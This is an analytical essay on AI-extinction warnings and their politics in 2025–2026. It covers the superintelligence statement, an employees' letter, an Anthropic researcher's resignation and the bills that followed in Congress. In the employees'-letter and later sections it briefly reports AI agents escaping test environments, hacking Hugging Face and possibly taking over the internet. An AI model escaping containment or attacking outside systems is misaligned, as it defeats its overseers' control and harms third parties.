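The extinction statement of May 2023 carried weight because professors and the heads of AI companies signed it. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, published a statement with a much more varied group of signatories. Daily Sabah's *Prince Harry, Meghan join hundreds urging AI superintelligence ban* reported more than 700 on the first day. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed again. Other signatories included Prince Harry, the rapper will.i.am, a retired admiral who had chaired the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, two evangelical leaders and an adviser to the Pope on AI. Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, both signed.

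The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all intellectual work. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Extinction comes up only in the introduction, at the end of a list of worries that starts with people becoming economically obsolete.

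Unlike an expert's signature, Prince Harry's gives readers no reason to believe a claim about what machines will do, and he didn't claim any expertise. Bannon's and Rice's names together mainly show politicians that supporters of either party can hold this view, which adds to the claim's legitimacy without giving anyone more reason to think it is true.

The signatories again disagreed about what they had signed. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a later copy of the launch release, quotes Russell saying that the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. In the same release, Max Tegmark said that experts "want to ban it". He also said that 95% of Americans didn't want a race to superintelligence. In the institute's poll, 5% supported the current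 unregulated development of AI, but the rest did not necessarily oppose a race. A better figure from the same poll is the 64% who thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable.

Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) reported that Silicon Valley had ignored the institute's previous call for a halt. Silicon Valley ignored this one too, but the public kept signing. By 26 July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, about 5,000 of them from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

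### Unions, churches and campaign groups

The institute's next text relied much less on experts. A coalition wrote *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) over several workshops, met in New Orleans in January 2026 to ratify it, and published it on 4 March. The organisations behind it include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the consumer group Public Citizen, along with groups that campaign mainly about AI catastrophe, such as ControlAI and Pause AI.

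The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) contains 33 principles, and the signatories agreed with their "spirit". The topics include monopolies, children's attachment to chatbots, labels for AI-generated content, data privacy and criminal penalties for executives. One principle is a prohibition on superintelligence, in nearly the same words as the October statement. The word "extinction" does not appear in the declaration.

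This range of subjects attracted people from both AI safety and AI ethics. Hardin (2026), in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, names Bengio and Russell as endorsers, along with Meredith Whittaker of the Signal Foundation, who had co-founded the AI Now Institute to study AI's present harms. The Future of Life Institute was also spending up to $8 million on its Protect What's Human campaign. An organisation founded to prevent extreme risks was therefore paying to promote rules about children and jobs, which counts somewhat against the distraction argument. The choice also made sense as campaigning, because jobs and children had been the strongest themes in the October 2025 message test and extinction the weakest.

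The unions had their own reasons to join. In April, union leaders appeared with Senator Bernie Sanders to attack "AI oligarchs". Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026) quotes Sanders accusing the richest people on Earth of wanting to "replace human workers". A union that fears for its members' jobs can support a ban on superintelligence without any opinion on extinction. The organisers built such a broad coalition partly by leaving out the extinction claim that had started the campaign. Tegmark called the coalition's breadth striking in a polarised time, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*.

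| | Main signatories | Request | Mention of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | AI professors and company heads | Make the risk a global priority | In the statement itself |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Scientists, politicians, clergy, celebrities and the public | Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and has public support | In the introduction |
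| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Unions, religious bodies and campaign groups | 33 principles | None |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Employees of leading AI companies | Develop tools for slowing AI | None |

### The employees' letter

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their companies could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people could learn to understand or control it. Because no company or country wanted to slow down alone, the employees asked the US government to back international work on the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI ...".

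The signatories were not yet asking anyone to slow down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, correctly described the tools as something to use if a slowdown became necessary. A CNN report, ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), misreported this as a demand for a slowdown, although some signatories did want one. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, later wrote in a thread archived by The Code that many employees "desperately want to slow down" and that this was the intent of the letter.

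News reports give different numbers of signatories because the list kept growing. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the count on the day of publication. A copy of the letter from 29 July has 1,171 names, and Nolan reported more than 1,200 that afternoon. Willison (2026) found 1,324 on 2 August, and by mid-September the total was roughly 1,400. None of these figures shows what share of the companies' staff agreed.

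The signatories were as notable for their seniority as for their number, and included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, several of his co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. None of Meta's leaders had signed the extinction statement in 2023. But Meta's position was unsettled, because on the same day its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as a safeguard against control by a few companies and governments. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that Sam Altman told journalists OpenAI researchers had helped shape the employees' letter, while his company supported investment in open AI technology.

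A chief executive who asks the government for help in slowing down faces the objection that he could start with his own company. The signatories answered that a company that slows down alone loses ground to rivals and may not make the world any safer. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, accepted this only in part. He signed to establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate, as the organisers of the 2023 statement had hoped to do for extinction risk. But he also wanted laboratories to start designing the tools voluntarily before the government got involved.

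### A resignation from Anthropic

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

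Coxon's most important claim was that the people building AI, including his colleagues, "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is over, and that senior people who sounded sensible in the press were afraid in private. Hajdari reports in *'A gamble with our lives'* that Coxon thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but believed less careful developers would take their place if they slowed down. He suggested that avoiding a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable, and he urged researchers at the companies to call for different conditions.

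A pretraining researcher knows what people say at work, though he has no special way of knowing whether AI will kill everyone. His colleagues could have contradicted him if he was wrong, but several supported his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the probability above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Marks wrote that such an outcome could happen in the next few years and that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* summarised these statements as a warning that AI could destroy humanity this decade, although Hubinger's estimate covers the period up to 2036.

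Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected more replies. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, said the sentiment was common among her peers. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, agreed that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he didn't know how likely literal extinction was, but he thought AI could go badly in several ways and called the pace of development terrifying.

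These replies are good evidence that the fear was sincere and fairly common among safety researchers. They are weaker evidence about the companies as a whole, because employees who thought Coxon was exaggerating had less reason to reply, and contradicting a popular post about the end of the world is unpleasant.

Coxon's accusation of irresponsibility has less support. He told Axios' *Scoop* that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to get ahead of its competitors. He was worried that pressure to race would force the company to cut corners later. He had also worked at Anthropic only briefly, for about four months by his account and six weeks according to some critics.

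Better-known people then supported the warning. Hinton told the BBC he estimated a 10% chance of extinction. Paul Christiano was a co-author with Amodei of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and a former head of safety at the US government's AI standards centre. According to Semafor, he wrote that recent progress had led him to see a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He added that most people could die. In the same week, OpenAI announced that he was joining the board of its foundation.

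### Amodei's answer

On 13 September, Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," as the blogger paddo (2026) quotes in *I Agree With Jacob*. According to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he also said that day that the industry had lied about the risks for too long and that "we need to slow down".

Amodei had just explained what he meant by slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He had changed his mind because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a fanatical collective. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading company with the same kind of access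 as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators.

Coxon and Amodei therefore largely agreed about the danger but disagreed about the remedy. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November, so Paddo's view that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing" was too harsh. But having evaluators watch a company build a dangerous system is a much milder remedy than banning the company from building it.

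Amodei also distinguished himself from earlier alarmists. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, Amodei (2026) warned against "doomerism" and complained that in 2023 and 2024 some of the "least sensible voices" had risen to the top, using language that resembled religion or science fiction. In September he wrote that a pause in 2023 had "made little sense" because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He asked what anyone would have done with the extra time, although the pause letter's signatories had proposed that laboratories and independent experts use it to write shared safety rules. Amodei's objection is reasonable as a point about research, but it is also boundary-work, because it makes slowing down respectable in 2026 without conceding that the people who asked for it in 2023 were right.

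### Why Coxon's warning spread

Coxon was much less eminent than Hinton, who had left Google in 2023 to speak freely. Yet his opening post had more than 100 million views within days and 169 million by 13 September. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares it with two earlier resignations:

| | Jan Leike | Mrinank Sharma | Jacob Coxon |
|---|---|---|---|
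| Left | OpenAI, May 2024 | Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic, September 2026 |
| Warning | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | "The world is in peril" | AI could "kill us all" by the end of the decade |
| Views | 6.1 million | About 1 million | Over 100 million |

View counts can overstate how many people saw a post, since one person can see it several times, and seeing a post doesn't mean agreeing with it. The difference is still very large even after a generous allowance for this.

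The messages from Leike, Sharma and Coxon were quite different, although Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's. Leike complained about priorities at OpenAI. Sharma wrote that the peril came "not just from AI, or bioweapons, but from a whole series of interconnected crises", as quoted in The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises*. Coxon said that the people building AI thought it might kill everybody within a few years. That claim makes a better headline than the other two, whoever writes it, although paddo doubts that the message explains the reach of Coxon's post.

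The company he left also mattered. Fortune (2026) pointed out that critics of the industry had mostly targeted OpenAI, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) called his departure more striking because Anthropic had made responsible development part of its identity. But Sharma, who had led Anthropic's safeguards research, had also left the company, so its reputation can't explain the difference between the two departures.

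Confirmation by colleagues is a stronger explanation. Hubinger replied 83 minutes after Coxon's post about what AI developers believe. By 10 September his reply had 40.2 million views, against 24.1 million for the post it confirmed. Paddo calls what happened a "preference cascade", a term borrowed from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in which people who had kept an opinion to themselves saw others express it and spoke up too. The organisers of the 2023 extinction statement wanted a very similar "coming-out". Still, many people probably saw Hubinger's reply because Coxon's thread was already spreading. Hourly view counts from before and after the reply would help show which post drew viewers to the other.

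Coxon's forfeited shares are a weaker explanation for the post's reach. He left Anthropic two months before any of his equity there would have vested, so he gave it all up. According to Fortune (2026), this protected him from the charge that he stood to make millions. It makes him more credible, although he still owned equity in OpenAI. But the post already had over 115 million views when Axios reported the forfeiture, so the forfeiture cannot explain those views.

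Lichtenberg suggests that hostility to data centres had made the audience more receptive. Polls first showed majority opposition in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. Local opponents had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter. People who already disliked AI companies were probably more willing to believe the worst about them. But someone angry about an electricity bill isn't necessarily worried about extinction, and opinion had turned against data centres about six months before Coxon resigned.

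The summer's accidents had more to do with his subject. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had escaped test environments and entered real computer systems. Readers in 2026 could therefore remember an AI system out of control from the news, whereas they had to imagine one when Leike resigned in 2024. The change in the Engagious focus groups that August, after a real incident replaced the warnings of company heads, also suggests that real incidents affected public opinion.

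Publicity work also helped Coxon's thread spread. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting him 18 minutes before the thread appeared, and three accounts that post about AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. Paddo calls this an ordinary press embargo, which seems right.

The last explanation doesn't depend on anything specific to Coxon's warning. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use the term "availability cascade" for a belief that grows through repetition. People judge a danger partly by how easily examples come to mind. When somebody describes a danger vividly, others repeat the description, and each repetition makes the danger easier to remember and so seem more plausible. Some people join in because they take everyone else's concern as evidence, and others because they don't want to seem indifferent.

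A large number of endorsements may contain little evidence if they result from a related process, the information cascade. Suppose that each reader has a private hunch about whether a warning is justified, and that these hunches are right two times in three. The first two readers say publicly that the warning is justified. The third has the opposite hunch but agrees with them, reasoning that two hunches outweigh one. Every later reader is in the same position, so a thousand endorsements contain no more information than the first two. If the warning is unjustified, there is a one in nine chance that the first two readers are both wrong and start the cascade.

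Lichtenberg rightly adds that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. The reach of Coxon's posts is therefore not evidence of whether he was right. Hubinger and Marks, however, drew on their own conversations when they described what their colleagues believed, so they were not simply repeating what others said. Their agreement that AI might kill everyone is less independent, since AI safety researchers read much the same arguments and discuss them with one another.

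A cascade can explain how a small early advantage becomes a huge one, but that explanation fits almost any viral post. The most likely sources of the early advantage here are Coxon's blunt wording, the recent accidents and the quick replies from colleagues. Nobody can say how much each contributed, because all three occurred together in a single case.

### "Doom loop"

Emil Michael, the US Defense Department's chief technology officer, rejected the warning two days after Coxon's resignation. He said it was easy to get caught up in "this sort of doom loop", and described the post as all the fears coming together in one well-written tweet. According to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, he thought that the free market, cooperation within the industry and engagement with government could reduce the harms. He didn't address anything that Coxon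 or Hubinger had claimed. Michael's department was in a court dispute with Anthropic over limits on the military use of its models, and had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from the company.

Gary Marcus, the psychologist who had testified beside Altman in 2023, made a better objection. He took cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but knew of no realistic scenario in which AI would kill all humans. The insiders' posts did little to answer him. Even Amodei's scenario, in which a swarm takes over the internet, would by his estimate do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage at first, far short of extinction. Amodei expected the damage to grow as AI became more powerful, but this forecast did not include the steps to extinction that Marcus was asking for. Axios conceded that the warnings were vague and "impossible to validate or appraise", but argued that it would be reckless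 to ignore people who had seen unreleased models.

Other critics accepted that the insiders were sincere but blamed them for continuing their work. The writer Cal Newport argued that companies could stop building unpredictable long-running agents with almost no effect on their expected revenue. He guessed that they continued because of a Silicon Valley belief in salvation through superintelligence. That guess is hard to test. His claim about revenue is doubtful because investors were valuing these companies partly on the work such agents might do.

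### The warnings and the share sale

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Coxon resigned, so the general accusation of hype became more specific. The accusation was now that the company was advertising its technology's power to investors by saying that the technology could end the world. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) wrote that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, and was boasting to investors of a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf was willing to grant that Amodei's concern was genuine, but doubted that the industry should regulate itself.

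Critics also cited Anthropic's conduct. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reported that the company had abandoned a unilateral safety commitment in February, a month after Amodei warned of a serious challenge to civilisation. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, insisted that the fear was not marketing and that he would give up his equity for a 1% better chance of survival. Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would really do so once the share sale had raised billions.

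What Hubinger wrote is hard to explain as marketing. A company would hardly want the head of its alignment research to announce that it has no plan for controlling its product, even if it wanted investors to hear that the product is immensely powerful. The warnings also created a political risk for the offering. David Sacks, who chaired the president's council of science advisers, said the offering "must be paused" until someone could investigate the whistleblower's claims.

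Anthropic's initial public offering went ahead on 19 November and was the largest on record, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). The warnings clearly didn't ruin the sale, but its success doesn't show that they helped. Investors were also weighing the company's growing profits and new models, and Anthropic's shares weren't listed in September, so there was no market price that could have moved on the news.

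### What Congress did

Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days of Coxon's posts. Sanders said that AI's own developers "admit that it could threaten the future of humanity". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Politicians with very little else in common were speaking officially about extinction, and Lichtenberg found no response as quick or as bipartisan after the earlier resignations.

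Politicians gave speeches more readily than they scheduled hearings. Common Dreams quotes Paul Williams, who runs a policy research centre, complaining that the Senate's commerce committee, which Cruz chaired, had no AI hearings scheduled for the next four months and was giving priority to a bill on college sports. Senate committees often announce hearings only a week or so ahead, so the empty calendar is weak evidence of what Cruz intended, but it still contrasts notably with his words.

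The main bills did not originate with Coxon. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September, five days before he resigned. It would permanently outlaw the development of superintelligence in the United States and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules. Violations would carry prison sentences of up to 20 years. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would instead establish oversight of advanced models, and Representative Lori Trahan used Coxon's resignation to argue for it. Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan had introduced a narrower bill that would direct a federal standards agency to monitor how much AI research AI systems were doing, the development that most worried the signatories of the July letter. Coxon gave the sponsors of these bills a new argument and a large audience, but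 there is no sign that he changed the text of any bill.

The executive branch took some smaller steps. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) welcomed a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he said advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and take control in January 2027. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), an analysis by Transformer, judged that few people had voted on the basis of AI but that strong legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature. The superintelligence ban had not become law by early December. If the old Congress does not finish work on it, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new one.

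Casar, the congressman who wanted to outlaw superintelligence, had by then chosen a narrower target. Reason reported in November that his priority for the next Congress was a ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Amodei, a chief executive trying to build powerful AI safely, still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" that month, but he too favoured restricting recursive self-improvement. One of his five proposed principles for legislation was a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.
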